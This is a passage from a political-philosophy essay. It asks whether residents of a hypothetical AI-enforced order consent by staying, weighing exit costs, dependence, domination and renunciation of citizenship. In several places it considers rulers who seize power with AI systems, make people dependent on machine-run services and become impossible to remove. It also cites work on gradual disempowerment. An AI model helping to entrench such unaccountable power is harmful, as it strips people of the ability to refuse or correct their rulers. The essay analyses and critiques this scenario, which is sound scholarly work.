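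Simmons had by then revised his view to require only that a person intend to *communicate* consent. On this view, someone consents when she tells the police they may search her home while secretly planning to turn them away, because she means to be understood as agreeing. But Puryear points out that he was not trying to communicate anything at the terminal either. His example supports Raz's view that a belief about what one's act will do is enough for consent.

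In Puryear's second example, adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer, a host tells his guests that they needn't leave early, but that he will treat anyone still there after ten o'clock as having agreed to a cleaning charge on her credit card. One guest hears this and plans to leave in time, but gets caught up in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge her, even though she never intended to stay. Since remaining in a country is also a way of not doing something, he concludes that residents need not have intended to remain to have consented.

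Both examples are convincing, but each includes a notice, and states do not normally give one. The host also has a right to decide what happens in his house. If a neighbour came to the guest's own home and told her she would owe him money unless she left by ten, she could ignore him. A government and its residents are disputing whether it is like the host or the neighbour, and as Locke recognised in the case of conquerors, a ruler cannot settle that by making such an announcement.

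After these replies, the requirement that a person aim to consent seems too strong. Hume's point about belief remains a good objection to existing states, which never ask the people born in them whether they consent. It would have little force against an AI-enforced order that did ask. The replies do not answer the usurper example. A usurper could nail a notice to every door stating that all who remain accept his authority. His subjects would then know exactly what he took their staying to mean, but they would not have consented to his rule.

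Beran later gave up on tacit consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted in 1987 that only express consent creates political obligation, and proposed that states formally ask their members for it. Those who refused could leave, secede with like-minded people, or live in a territory reserved for dissenters. Critics doubt that even these options would make the agreement voluntary, but a government would at least know who had agreed.

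### Allegiance without consent

Hume still thought that people have a duty to obey their governments, but he thought this duty never depended on consent. His reason was that "society could not otherwise subsist" (37). He argued that people can't live together in large numbers without laws, magistrates and judges to protect the weak from the strong, and that these soon lose their authority if people do not obey them (35).

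Hume argues that appealing to a promise adds nothing to the explanation of why we must obey. If we must obey because we promised to, we still need a reason to keep promises, and Hume thinks the only good one is that trade and cooperation would collapse if people did not (36). In the *Treatise*, he had called promises "human inventions, founded on the necessities and interests of society". For him, allegiance has the same foundation, so the consent theorist needlessly explains one useful duty by another.

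A defender of the invented order who adopted this view could stop relying on emigration rates. If the order kept the peace, protected property and settled disputes, its residents would have a duty to obey it whether one in a thousand or one in five left each year, and even if the border were closed. An order that did this better than any human government would seem to have an especially good claim to obedience.

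A government's origins might not matter much either. Hume calls the general duty to obey some government very strong, but he admits that it is often uncertain which government people should obey (45). He gives considerable weight to present possession because revolutions are so destructive. He notes that the people of the Roman world were extremely grateful to Augustus for an authority he had established by violence (30). Rulers who seized power with AI systems, governed well and could never be removed could use these arguments to justify their rule.

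Hume still limits rulers' authority. In *Of the measures of allegiance*, another section of the *Treatise*, he says that the duty to obey ends when a ruler's oppression becomes "perfectly intolerable", because people are no longer getting the security that gave rise to it. He argues that we have to allow such exceptions because rulers still have the same passions as everyone else. The people who choose an AI enforcer's goals may also be greedy or cruel, even if, as a defender might argue, the AI itself is not. Hume also observes that a ruler has an interest in justice in disputes among his subjects, but not in disputes between them and himself.

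The limit is also distant. In *Of Passive Obedience*, Hume sides with those who treat resistance as a last refuge, when the public is in the highest danger from violence and tyranny. A government could be much worse than its residents deserve without reaching that point. He also writes there, about the British constitution, that "a right without a remedy would be an absurdity". The remedy he means is resistance, which AI enforcers might make hopeless.

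Consent theorists have several answers to Hume. One comes from Dietrich (2014), who defends a Lockean view in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* and argues that people's interest in having a state does not justify its power over them. Society's need for medical care, for example, may explain why patients must pay the fees they agree to, but it doesn't permit a surgeon to operate on anyone who would benefit and then send a bill. Even if the duties to keep promises and to obey magistrates both exist because they are useful, a person can refuse to make a promise, but she cannot refuse allegiance if it is based directly on utility.

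People need some government, but a human administration would meet that need equally well, so the need alone can't show that they must obey a particular AI-enforced order. Hume would point to the disorder that replacing it would cause. That is a serious reply where AI systems run the courts, the police and the power supply all at once. But if the rulers built the order so that nobody could safely remove it, they would be appealing to a danger they had created.

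Utility may also be too weak a basis for political obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a debtor who could do more good by giving his money to charity than by repaying his debt. If people should always do whatever produces the most good, he should not repay his creditors, and a resident should break any law when breaking it would do more good. Some philosophers have tried to avoid this result by judging general rules, instead of single acts, by their utility, but the encyclopedia reports a consensus that even the most sophisticated attempts to base political obligation on utility have failed.

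Superior ability does not make up for a lack of consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which considers whether a superintelligent AI could govern legitimately, cites the philosopher Daniel Viehoff for the view that expert knowledge does not give anyone political authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a crisis of legitimacy, because people also care about who authorised it.

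If most residents thought that machines had no right to rule them, their opinion would count against the order on Hume's own terms, since he holds that in moral questions there is no standard except general opinion (46). But he also holds that people come to regard almost any government as lawful once it has lasted long enough, and an AI-enforced order could last long enough for that to happen.

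## What leaving costs and what staying then shows

Hume's peasant stays because leaving would ruin him. Most people are better placed than that and could leave at some price, which might be a plane ticket for one person and the loss of her family for another. A short formula covers the peasant and everyone else. Let *I* be the value a person places on life inside the territory, *O* the value she places on life outside it, and *C* her exit cost, all on one scale. She stays when

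*I* ≥ *O* − *C*

or, in other words, when *O* − *I* is no greater than *C*. If she stays, an observer can infer only that she does not think life outside is better by more than it would cost her to leave.

Suppose she rates life inside at 60 and life outside at 90, and her exit cost is 40. Leaving would bring her 90 − 40 = 50, so she stays, even though she rates life outside 30 points higher. If her exit cost falls to 20 and her ratings stay the same, leaving would bring her 70, so she goes.

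If we know that a resident's exit cost is 40 and see her stay, we can rule out that she prefers living elsewhere by more than 40. She might still prefer it by 39, be indifferent, or love where she lives. This partly answers how hard leaving must be before staying stops counting as a sign of consent. Staying gradually becomes weaker evidence as the cost rises, because a higher cost can hide more discontent. Once the cost exceeds the strongest preference anyone has for living elsewhere, everybody stays and we learn nothing from it. The liberty condition needs a separate judgement about when a cost is too high to leave someone a fair choice. Simmons's rough standard is that objecting must be reasonably easy and not extremely harmful.

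Leaving is better evidence of what people think of a country than staying. Someone who leaves at a cost of 40 must think life outside is better by more than 40. So in the invented country, the 10,000 people who leave each year reveal more about their opinions than the 9,990,000 who stay.

*I* and *O* are what a person believes life in each place would be worth to her, and she may be wrong. If life outside would be worth 90 to her but she expects it to be worth 70, she stays even when the cost of leaving is only 20. *I* and *O* are also ratings of places to live, not governments. A man may rate life inside at 95 because he likes the fishing there and still deny that his rulers have any right to rule.

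### People who stay where they would do better

The polling company Gallup regularly asks people to compare *I* and *O* with most of the cost removed. It asks whether they would ideally like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity, or would prefer to go on living where they are. Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* reports Gallup's 2025 results, which draw on interviews with more than 144,000 adults in 140 countries. About 15 per cent, which amounts to some 900 million people worldwide, said they would like to leave the country they were still living in. If the invented country matched the world average, 150 in every thousand adults would want to leave for good, while one resident in a thousand did so each year.

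Poverty can't be the whole explanation. The wish to move is most common in sub-Saharan Africa, at 33 per cent, but it is also 21 per cent in the European Union and 20 per cent in the United States and Canada. Among American women aged 15 to 44, it rose from 10 per cent in 2014 to 40 per cent in 2025. Most of these women could probably afford a plane ticket, so they may stay because of visa rules, jobs or relatives, or because the wish isn't very strong. Ray and Pugliese warn that wanting to move is not the same as intending to. Saying yes to a pollster commits no one to moving, and people may understand very different things by "opportunity". The pollsters also didn't ask about authority, and many who would like to move may simply want higher wages.

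An experiment in Rangpur, in north-western Bangladesh, shows what people do when someone lowers the cost of leaving. Between planting and harvest, farm work there dries up and rice prices rise, causing a regular seasonal hunger known as *monga*. Nearby cities offer work in construction or pulling rickshaws during these months, yet many poor families sent nobody. In *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014) tested whether a small payment would lead more of them to migrate. They chose 19 households in each of 100 villages, all of which owned less than half an acre of land and had gone without meals during the previous year's *monga*. In 37 randomly selected villages, households could receive 600 taka (about $8.50, enough for a return journey) if one member migrated for the season. In a second group of villages, they could borrow the money on the same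 condition. A third group received only information about jobs, and a fourth received nothing.

The money raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 36 to 58 per cent, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*, and the loan worked about as well as the gift. So roughly a third of the households that stayed at home without the money would have sent someone with it. They would also have gained from it. Bryan and colleagues estimate that, because of migration, the family members left behind spent 30 to 35 per cent more and ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day. A year after the payments stopped, households in the villages that had received them were still 10 percentage points more likely to send a migrant, and after three years the difference was 8 points. Once they had tried the journey, many families evidently thought it worth making at their own expense.

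The bus fare was probably only a small part of what kept families from leaving. Bryan and colleagues suggest that families feared they would pay for the journey, find no work and come home to a household already close to starving. For a family in that position, a likely gain doesn't make up for a small chance of disaster. Later experiments in 2011 supported this explanation. Insurance against a failed trip led as many households to migrate as the original offer had, while credit they could spend on anything had less effect.

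But the explanation is incomplete, because families could have saved 600 taka in a good year. When the researchers allowed for saving in their model, the simulated households soon saved enough and left. Only an implausibly strong dislike of risk would have kept as many at home as actually stayed. The researchers concede that they do not fully understand why people stayed, even though they had a randomised trial and detailed surveys of every household, which provide far more information about residents than an exit rate does.

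The programme raised migration much less when it grew. In a preliminary draft of *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) report that loans offered to more than 150,000 households a year in 2017 and 2018 raised migration by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 25 to 40 in two earlier pilots. The 2018 loans had no effect in districts new to the programme, although households there had much the same recorded characteristics.

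Their main explanation is that the loans went to the wrong people. The lender judged its loan officers by how many loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those who already planned to go. In 2018 only just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one. If this explanation is right, most of the decline is not evidence that cost matters less than the pilots suggested. But it does not account for the new districts, so we should not assume that a small payment would move people everywhere. A government that offered to pay its residents' fares abroad could have the same problem. People who were leaving anyway would apply first, and the offer might never reach those who were staying because of the cost.

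The migrants in Bangladesh moved for a season within one country, so their case is only an analogy for exit. A study from Iceland deals with permanent moves, although again from a town and not from a state. In 1973 a volcano erupted on the Westman Islands, a fishing community of 5,200 people (Columbia Business School, *The Gift of Moving*, 2018), and lava covered a third of the houses. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) uses the eruption as a natural experiment, because families who lost their houses were much more likely to move away for good, and which families lost them depended largely on where the lava happened to flow.

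Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the children who moved because of the eruption earned roughly 83 per cent more a year and got 3.5 more years of schooling than they otherwise would have, according to the paper's conclusion, which the blogger himaginary (2021) quotes in *溶岩流の岸辺のアルバム*. They caution that these estimates are statistically very uncertain. People who were over 25 at the time, mostly the parents, ended up slightly worse off.

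Age alone could produce some of this difference. The losses from moving come mostly at the start, while the gains build up over many years. If life elsewhere is better by 3 a year and moving brings a one-time loss of 40, someone with forty years ahead of her gains 80 on balance, while someone with ten years loses 10. They could rate both places identically and still make opposite choices. Nakamura and colleagues instead emphasise how well people suit the place where they were born. The town was fairly rich, but a child with no talent for fishing might have had a much better career elsewhere.

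Earnings are only part of what people value, and some of those who moved may have missed the islands all their lives. Still, parents who kept their house and returned to it may have chosen sensibly for themselves while leaving their children worse off. Locke insisted that each person consents separately on coming of age. But by then his parents' choice of home has shaped his friendships, schooling and skills, and so how much he would lose by leaving.

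### Residents who could easily leave

In *The Theology of Liberalism*, the Harvard political theorist Eric Nelson turns Hume's objection into an argument for tacit consent. Mises Wire's *Failing to Emigrate Does Not Mean You Give Consent to the State* (2019) quotes and criticises the argument. Nelson points out that some residents speak several languages, have plenty of money abroad and could easily find work there. If the peasant does not consent because he isn't free to leave, then residents who are free to leave and choose to stay do seem to consent. On this reading, Hume denied only that "every individual" has consented, which leaves room for many who have.

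Nelson also defends tacit consent because he thinks any plausible theory of popular self-government depends on it. Without it, he says, we might have to concede that no people governs itself, if that means actually consenting to the basic structure of its society. According to Harvard Magazine's *Can perfect equality exist?* (2019), he allows that tacit consent may consist merely of participating in the society that a government administers.

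According to a reply in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, Nelson has made a logical mistake. Hume says that staying shows consent *only if* a person is free to leave, which doesn't imply that staying shows consent *whenever* a person is free to leave. In the reply's example, a columnist announces that anyone who voluntarily clicks on his article owes him $150. Readers who click by accident owe him nothing, but that doesn't show that the others should pay.

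This criticism is correct, and Nelson needs a separate reason to think that free residents consent. He appeals to Hume's example of two men who row a boat together by convention, without promising each other anything. But as the reply points out, two people can agree to cooperate without being bound to continue. Nelson could have found better support in Hume's exception for foreign settlers, but a settler takes a definite step that a rich lifelong resident has not taken.

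Suppose Nelson is right anyway, and one in twenty residents of the invented country could leave without much difficulty. At most half a million people would then have consented by staying, and the other 9.5 million would not have. The government's authority would rest on the agreement of people with money abroad, and it could not claim that the poor had agreed.

An obvious remedy is to make leaving easy for everyone. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues for something close to this in his book *Free to Move* (2020). He uses the term "foot voting" for choosing a government by moving to the place it governs. In *Foot Voting isn't Just About Pursuing Narrow Economic Self-Interest*, he lists consent theory among the accounts of political freedom that the book uses to defend foot voting. His Cato Unbound essay, *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough*, adds that about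 a third of the world's people live under authoritarian regimes, and that emigrating is probably their only hope of making any political choice.

The formula partly supports him. If the exit cost falls from 40 to 5, a resident who stays can't think life outside is better by more than 5. She also comes closer to meeting the liberty condition. But a lower exit cost doesn't help her meet the knowledge condition, which requires her to know that the government will treat her staying as agreement.

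Easy exit could also weaken the people who remain. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), worried that those most able to press for reform would leave instead. In the Cato Unbound essay, Somin replies that this happens only under narrow conditions. Those who leave must be able to win reforms the others could not win alone, prefer to leave even though they would probably succeed, and have ways to leave that the others lack. He finds the first two conditions hard to combine, since people who could get what they want at home have little reason to move, and the third matters less as movement becomes easier for everyone. He adds that governments may reform on their own initiative to keep the taxes of people who might leave.

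That last incentive might not operate in an AI-enforced order. If AI systems did most of the productive work, the rulers would lose little revenue when 10,000 people left, and they might be pleased to see their critics go. Those who remained would have a freer choice than before, but threatening to leave would give them no leverage over the government.

### Which costs a government answers for

No government can reduce exit costs to zero, so the question is which costs it has a duty to remove. The philosopher Brian Barry discussed a similar question about churches and cultural groups in an essay that Matravers and Pike (2003) reprint in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*. He thought a liberal state should let such groups keep rules that treat their members unequally, because people value the freedom to associate as they like. In his view, a church may expel members who disobey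 but must not otherwise penalise them, and those who leave or are expelled must not suffer "gratuitous losses".

Barry also thought that people with a right to leave must be able to use it. His example is the Peace of Augsburg, the sixteenth-century settlement that let each German prince decide the religion of his territory. Subjects who could not accept their prince's religion had a right to emigrate, but they first had to pay off their debts to him, and some could not afford to. Barry saw the same fault in modern writers who stress the right to leave a cultural group but don't insist that its members be able to exercise it. An AI-enforced order that opened its border but charged leavers for their schooling would likewise keep in anyone who could not pay.

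His rule for churches does not apply neatly to states. A woman whose church expels her keeps her house, her job and her right to live among people who speak her language, but if a state expels her she may lose all of these, even if it adds no further penalty. His idea of a gratuitous loss is still useful, because we can ask who causes each loss and whether it is necessary.

The government might impose some losses directly, such as by seizing a leaver's house or dismissing her brother from his job. She could leave without these losses, so they are gratuitous, and the government is plainly responsible. Other losses come from private people, such as friends who stop writing to her, and freedom of association protects their choice. The government is not to blame unless it has encouraged them, for example by having an AI system lower the credit rating of anyone who keeps in touch with emigrants.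 Some losses are nobody's doing, such as living far from the coast where she grew up. A government can't prevent homesickness, although it could pay for visits.

The origin of a cost determines whom she may blame for it, but does not change the formula. If her exit cost is 40, her staying is equally weak evidence whether that cost comes from a fine, broken friendships or homesickness. In Hume's example, the captain is not to blame for the sea, but the danger of drowning still makes a passenger's staying aboard weak evidence.

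Why leaving is hard would matter more if the order asked residents to sign something. A promise to a robber does not bind, but Hume thought a wounded man's promise to his surgeon does. He attributed the difference entirely to public interest and convenience. A consent theorist could say instead that the promises differ because the robber creates the danger and the surgeon does not. On that view, a resident who signed because leaving was hard might be bound if distance made it hard, but not if the government did.

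### Losing a benefit and paying a penalty

A rich AI-enforced order might never need to penalise people who leave, because residents would stay for what it gave them. Its defender could say that people who stay for the free medical care have a good reason. A critic could answer that losing the care by leaving works just like a fine.

To compare the two, we have to count each loss only once, so if a resident's rating of life inside already includes the medical care, we leave it out of her exit cost. Take a woman and a man who both rate life outside at 50. She rates life inside at 60, of which 25 comes from the order's medical care, and she has no separate exit cost. He rates life inside at 35 and would pay a fine worth 25 if he left, so he would end up with only 25. Both are better off by 10 if they stay, and both do.

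They behave identically but have different preferences. She would choose the order's territory over the outside even if moving were free, while he would leave at once if the government abolished the fine. So the defender is right that a benefit differs from a penalty, although nobody could detect the difference by watching who leaves.

We need a baseline to tell whether an order is taking something from a woman who emigrates or only ending a benefit. If it stops giving her medical care, she is no worse off than if it had never provided any. Taking her savings does leave her worse off. A pension can be harder to classify. Cancelling a pension that the order gave her freely ends a benefit, but if she paid into it for thirty years, the order is taking something she earned. Medical care may also be less of a gift than it seems if the order closed the private clinics before opening its own.

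Staying can still fail to count as consent when leaving means losing a benefit. In Simmons's example, board members must give up their company benefits to dissent. The company would not be penalising them, since it has no duty to provide benefits to people who no longer work there. But a member who needed the benefits would keep quiet whatever he thought of the proposal.

The order could find out why the woman stays by offering to pay for her treatment wherever she lived. Life outside would then be worth 75 to her and life inside would still be worth 60, so she would leave. The order has a duty not to fine the man, but it has no duty to make the woman this offer. If she did leave, though, we would know that she had been staying for the doctors, whatever she thought of the government's right to rule.

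## Dependence on the order and the lack of anywhere else to go

The woman who stays for her medical care would leave if the order paid for the same treatment abroad. But suppose only the order has the machines and drugs to treat her illness. Money would then be useless to her, just as a free ticket is useless to a man whom no other country will admit. In the stay-or-leave formula, life outside is worth very little to her and is not available to him at all, so making the journey free would help neither of them.

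### Living on what the order provides

In *Domination and Distributive Justice*, the political theorist Frank Lovett (2009) makes dependence central to his account of domination, which he describes as, roughly, the arbitrary power that some people or groups have over others who depend on them. A person can be dependent without being locked in. As Blunt (2015) explains the idea in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, it is enough that leaving the relationship would mean an unreasonable loss for her. Many kinds of loss can be that serious, including the loss of home and family. Money is least able to compensate for the loss of something she needs that only the order supplies.

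Domination requires more than dependence. Following Lovett and the philosopher Philip Pettit, Blunt lists three further conditions: the parties must be in a social relationship, one must have enough extra power to interfere in the other's choices, and the weaker party must have no way to check that power. Lovett considers power arbitrary when no impartial rules constrain it from outside, but Pettit considers it arbitrary unless something forces its holders to respect the interests of those under them.

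Suppose AI systems gave out food and medicine under published rules that even the rulers could not override. Residents would depend on the order completely, yet on Lovett's account it might not dominate them. On Pettit's account it would dominate them unless the rules also served their interests. If the rulers could change the rules whenever they liked, the residents would be dominated on both accounts, however generous the rations were.

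The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes something similar on a small scale. In some workplaces, algorithms have replaced managers. They assign workloads and cut the paid hours of workers who miss their targets, or fire them, and workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. But such a worker can still look for a job elsewhere, and her employer needs somebody to do the work.

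Residents of an AI-enforced order might have neither advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people whose labour nobody needs live on what others provide. A common proposal for such an economy is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Lovett thinks a just society would keep total domination as low as possible. BIEN's *Lovett, Frank (2010), A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2012), a short book notice, reports that he discusses a basic income in connection with this view.

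A basic income makes a worker less dependent on her employer, because she can resign without going hungry. But if there were no jobs and the order made the payments, everyone would depend on the order instead. If the payments continued abroad, a resident could reject the order by leaving and still keep her income. However, she would have to trust a government whose courts and territory she had left to keep paying her, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

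Dependence could also grow with time. People who let machines diagnose, teach and build for them may never learn to do these things themselves. A nurse who could have found work abroad at twenty-five might by fifty have no skill that anyone there wants, even if the order never tried to keep her from leaving.

Not all dependence is wrong. Babies and hospital patients depend on people who could easily harm them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some feminist philosophers object that theories such as Pettit's cast suspicion on ordinary care. Eva Kittay holds that a carer's power becomes domination only when the carer abuses it. A defender of the order might say that it looks after its residents as a good nurse does.

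Even if that is true, it answers only the accusation of domination. It doesn't show whether residents have consented, just as a captain's kindness wouldn't show whether the man on Hume's ship had consented to the captain's authority.

### Promises made by dependent people

The order might ask dependent residents for an explicit promise, as Beran proposed. In his analogy, adults who must consent or leave are like a patient who will die without hospital treatment. The patient dislikes the hospital's rules and had no part in making them, but can be admitted only by promising to follow them. Beran thinks the promise binds because being able to make it gives the patient an option they would otherwise lack.

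Klosko, in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, agrees about the patient but not about the state. A robber's victim also gains an option by being able to promise payment, yet the promise does not bind him. Klosko asks whether the person who receives a promise created the bad situation in order to obtain it, a test he calls independence. If one of the hospital's agents had infected the patient with a virus that only the hospital could cure, and the hospital then demanded half his income for life, the patient would owe it nothing even if he had promised to pay.

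By this test, a state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or leave is more like the robber, because she was living at home in peace until the state made its demand. An AI-enforced order that merely invented a better treatment would be more like the honest hospital. But if the order had outlawed every other clinic to make patients sign, their signatures would not bind them.

A case somewhere in between is more likely. Cheap machine medicine might bankrupt human clinics without anyone planning it, and twenty years later rulers might decide to treat only people who had sworn allegiance. Klosko reads his condition broadly, so even a loose connection between what someone did and what he later demands can invalidate a promise. But Klosko sets aside the hardest cases, in which someone helped cause a problem without meaning to extract anything. The case of a state that became indispensable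 by accident may be one of them.

### Rulers who do not need their people

Hume thought a prince would be wise to stop his subjects from emigrating to prevent the depopulation of his kingdom. A prince in 1748 needed people to farm, pay taxes and fight. Rulers who could get food, revenue and military force from machines would no longer have this reason to stop people from leaving.

An open border is weaker evidence in a political order's favour when its rulers do not need workers. A government that depends on its workers risks losing them by letting them leave, so we might reasonably take its open border as a sign of confidence or respect. Rulers who need no workers risk very little, so their border might be open because they respect people's choices or because they do not mind who goes.

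Research on existing autocracies is mixed on whether emigration threatens rulers. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, cites Pfaff and Kim's finding that protest falls as exit rises, which suggests that emigration can act as a safety valve. But he also cites work by Alemán and Woods suggesting that restricting emigration makes autocracies more stable, and Peters's argument that emigration to democracies undermines autocracies. Sharp thinks the safety valve probably works only when rulers keep most people in and encourage a few to leave.

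These findings apply to AI-enforced orders only by analogy, since every ruler in them still needed a population. A ruler who didn't need one could let opponents leave without having to stop anyone else from leaving. The open border that a defender cites as proof of consent would then also be the easiest way to get rid of opponents.

### Moving from one government to another

Now suppose the woman has recovered and could earn her living anywhere. If she emigrates, another state will tax her, police her and judge her disputes much as the first did. Sharp credits the philosopher Niko Kolodny with the worry that a right to emigrate may let people escape any particular state but not state power as such.

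American labour republicans raised a similar difficulty about employment in the nineteenth century. They argued that workers who owned no land or tools could refuse any one employer but not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a labour journal of the period: the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". These workers could choose their employer, but their choice did not show that they accepted having one.

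A consent theorist can answer that people often consent to a particular option even when they have to take one. A patient who must have an operation can still consent to a particular surgeon. That seems right, so staying could in principle express consent to this government even if everyone has to live under some government. But if every surgeon charges the same fee, the patient's choice of surgeon does not show that she thinks the fee is fair. Similarly, choosing one state over its neighbours can show a preference only about the things on which they differ, not acceptance of the demands they all make.

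Sharp gives four replies to Kolodny's worry. A person has a complaint against the particular state that holds power over her, even if another state would otherwise hold it. Being unable to escape one particular ruler is also worse, in one way, than being unable to escape rulers in general. The threat to leave can give people bargaining power even when the alternatives are no better. And states differ, so moving from a dictatorship to an average democracy may free someone from the worst kinds of subjection. Sharp mentions the American writer James Baldwin, who said that Turkey had saved his life.

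Two of these replies would be weaker in the invented country. Rulers who do not need their residents have little reason to bargain with them. How much states differ would depend on their neighbours. If the neighbours bought the same enforcement systems and copied the same laws, a resident free to move to twenty countries might find the same order in all of them. Sharp's replies are also meant to show that people should have a right to emigrate, and he does not think that those who stay have consented.

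Variety inside an order's borders would not replace exit, even if people could move freely among religious towns, farming districts and cities full of artists, each with its own customs. Sharp's thought experiment shows why. In it, Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids anyone to leave the enlarged country. Canadians can travel much further than before, so if freedom of movement were all that mattered, this ban would be less bad than a ban in the old, smaller Canada. Yet in one respect it seems just as bad, because they cannot get away from the government.

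For the same reason, moving from a farming district to a city would be no evidence of whether a person accepted an order that ruled both. If the same machines enforced the same basic laws in every district, a resident who hated those laws could move ten times and still live under them. The exit rate would be very low, and anyone who counted internal moves would wrongly conclude that people had many ways to refuse the order.

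### Settling where no government rules

Locke held that residents could leave and found a new state on unoccupied land, so they could in principle refuse every existing government, not only their own.

In paragraph 26, Hume doubts that such settlers would be free. A group who left to populate an uninhabited region "might dream of recovering their native freedom", but their prince would still call them his subjects, and most people would agree with him. In the next paragraph, Hume notes that if a man settled abroad, fought for his new ruler and was captured by his old prince, the law of every country condemned him to death. Princes usually spared such prisoners, but only because they had agreed with one another to do so to avoid reprisals.

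People could leave the territory of an AI-enforced order without escaping its power if it still taxed, watched or punished them abroad. Anyone who expected this would have little reason to leave, whatever they thought of their rulers.

States now claim almost all the habitable land on Earth, so the nearest thing to Locke's empty places may be the Moon or another planet. Settlers there would need manufactured air, and whoever controlled the supply would have far more power over them than Hume's prince had over his colonists, who didn't depend on him for air. If the order they had left owned the machines, the settlers would depend on it more than they had at home. If the settlers ran the machines themselves, newcomers and children would depend on whoever was in charge of them. People could move to a new settlement to escape one government, but they would find it hard to refuse every government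 there.

### Whether anyone is to blame

A defender of the order may say that none of this is its fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that weather and disease dominate us only metaphorically, because a complaint of domination is always a complaint about other people. The defender might add that if people cannot live together without some government, then the impossibility of living under none is like the weather, and dominates nobody because nobody imposed it.

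This defence has some force against the complaint that no stateless territory exists. It is much weaker at explaining why a resident cannot move to another state, because people made the borders, visas and guards and could change them. Sharp compares states that turn migrants back with the slave catchers of the American South. An enslaved person could not escape her owner partly because strangers would seize her and return her, so these strangers contributed to the owner's power over her without owning her themselves.

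On this view, if people cannot escape an order, its neighbours would bear some of the responsibility for that. The order itself would bear none if other countries refused its emigrants for reasons of their own, and a great deal if it had paid them to refuse or had conquered every place worth moving to.

The defence concerns blame, which does not affect whether staying shows consent. Even if the order does not dominate its residents, it does not follow that they consent by staying.

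### Giving people somewhere to go

Sharp thinks other states have a duty to let people in. On the usual view, a state may not stop people from leaving, but no other state has to accept them. Sharp argues that the reasons for the right to leave also support a limited right to enter. He defends the right to leave partly on grounds of social equality, because officials have great power over ordinary residents and that power is less objectionable when people can escape it. The argument then runs as follows:

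1. A right to leave makes a state's power escapable only if people can go somewhere else at a bearable cost.
2. States that exclude migrants knowingly help to keep them under the power they want to escape.
3. States should not knowingly help to maintain such inequality.
4. So states together have a duty to make sure that everyone has somewhere to go.

The second step is the most open to dispute, because a state that refuses a migrant might be said merely to decline to help her. Sharp answers that states do much more than that when they build walls, post guards and send people back. His conclusion is also fairly modest. He claims that each person must have at least one decent state to enter, so permission to move to North Korea would not count, and that states must share the burdens fairly. He does not claim that people may enter any country they like.

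His proposals would also help the invented country's residents in practical ways. He thinks a government should make it easier for its people to leave by helping them get visas, learn languages and find work, and by letting them return. A right to return is especially useful to someone who doesn't know what life outside is like, because she can try it without risking everything.

The order could open its own border, but that would not give its residents a right to enter other states. Governments that the order may not control would decide whom to admit, and they might refuse people who had no marketable skills or who needed expensive treatment. The residents most dependent on the order could therefore be those whom other countries were least willing to take.

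Sharp also does not think that a better migration system would make the residence theory work. He argues that some burdens of emigration cannot be removed, and that people have a moral right to stay where they are. If he is right, a government may not make a person's consent a condition of staying in her home.

### Refusing without a foreign country

Beran proposes a territory for dissenters, which they could move to without another state's permission. Klosko dismisses the idea in a footnote. Beran says little about what the territory would be like, so we cannot tell whether anyone would freely choose to live there. Moving there would also have all the disadvantages of emigration, since dissenters would still have to leave their homes and friends, and it would add the stigma of living among officially recognised dissenters.

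If the machines of an AI-enforced order guarded the territory's edge and supplied its electricity and medicine, the people inside would in practice still be under the order's authority. If the machines stayed out and supplied nothing, a sick dissenter might die there. The territory would be a real alternative only if its inhabitants could provide for themselves, and people who have come to depend on the order may no longer be able to.

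Klosko thinks secession, Beran's other alternative, could help some ethnic or religious minorities, but very few people overall. A dissenter would have to live among a concentrated group, most of whom wanted to secede, and be willing to accept the government they set up. Secession would not help critics of the order who were scattered across its cities.

Another possibility is to let dissenters stay but withdraw the state's benefits. Klosko thinks this need not be coercive, because a state that withdraws what it gave merely returns people to the position they would be in without it. He adds that the state should not punish children by cutting off their parents, tax dissenters for services it denies them, or stop them from finding other suppliers. The state also cannot easily withhold benefits such as national defence and the rule of law from only some residents.

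Withholding benefits from particular residents might be easier in an AI-enforced order, since machines that recognised everyone could answer one household's emergency calls and ignore another's. But Klosko's justification would then be in doubt, because it assumes that people who lose the state's benefits go back to how they would have lived without them. Residents whose jobs, farms and clinics had disappeared while the order was providing everything would have no such life to return to. Cutting them off could leave them much worse off than if the order had never existed, so few would dare to refuse.

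Erez (2025), in *Citizenship Renunciation without Emigration*, proposes a way to refuse citizenship without leaving the country. Many states let people give up their citizenship only if they live abroad or are moving there. Yet immigrants who have lived in a liberal democracy for decades can usually stay without becoming citizens. Erez argues that if these immigrants may live there as foreigners, people born as citizens should be able to choose the same status.

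Erez thinks renunciation would be valuable mainly as a public act of dissent. Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot, gave up his citizenship in Paris in 1948 to protest militarism, and the banker Oleg Tinkov gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Under his proposal, people could make the same protest without leaving their families or losing their homes.

The legal scholars Peter Schuck and Rogers Smith had already connected the idea with tacit consent in 1985. They proposed that any American should be able to renounce citizenship on coming of age and remain as a permanent resident, and that anyone who did not do so should count as having tacitly consented. This improves considerably on Locke's account, because it gives people a definite way to refuse consent without leaving the country. If residents of the invented country had this option, the number who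 took it would reveal far more dissent than the exit rate could.

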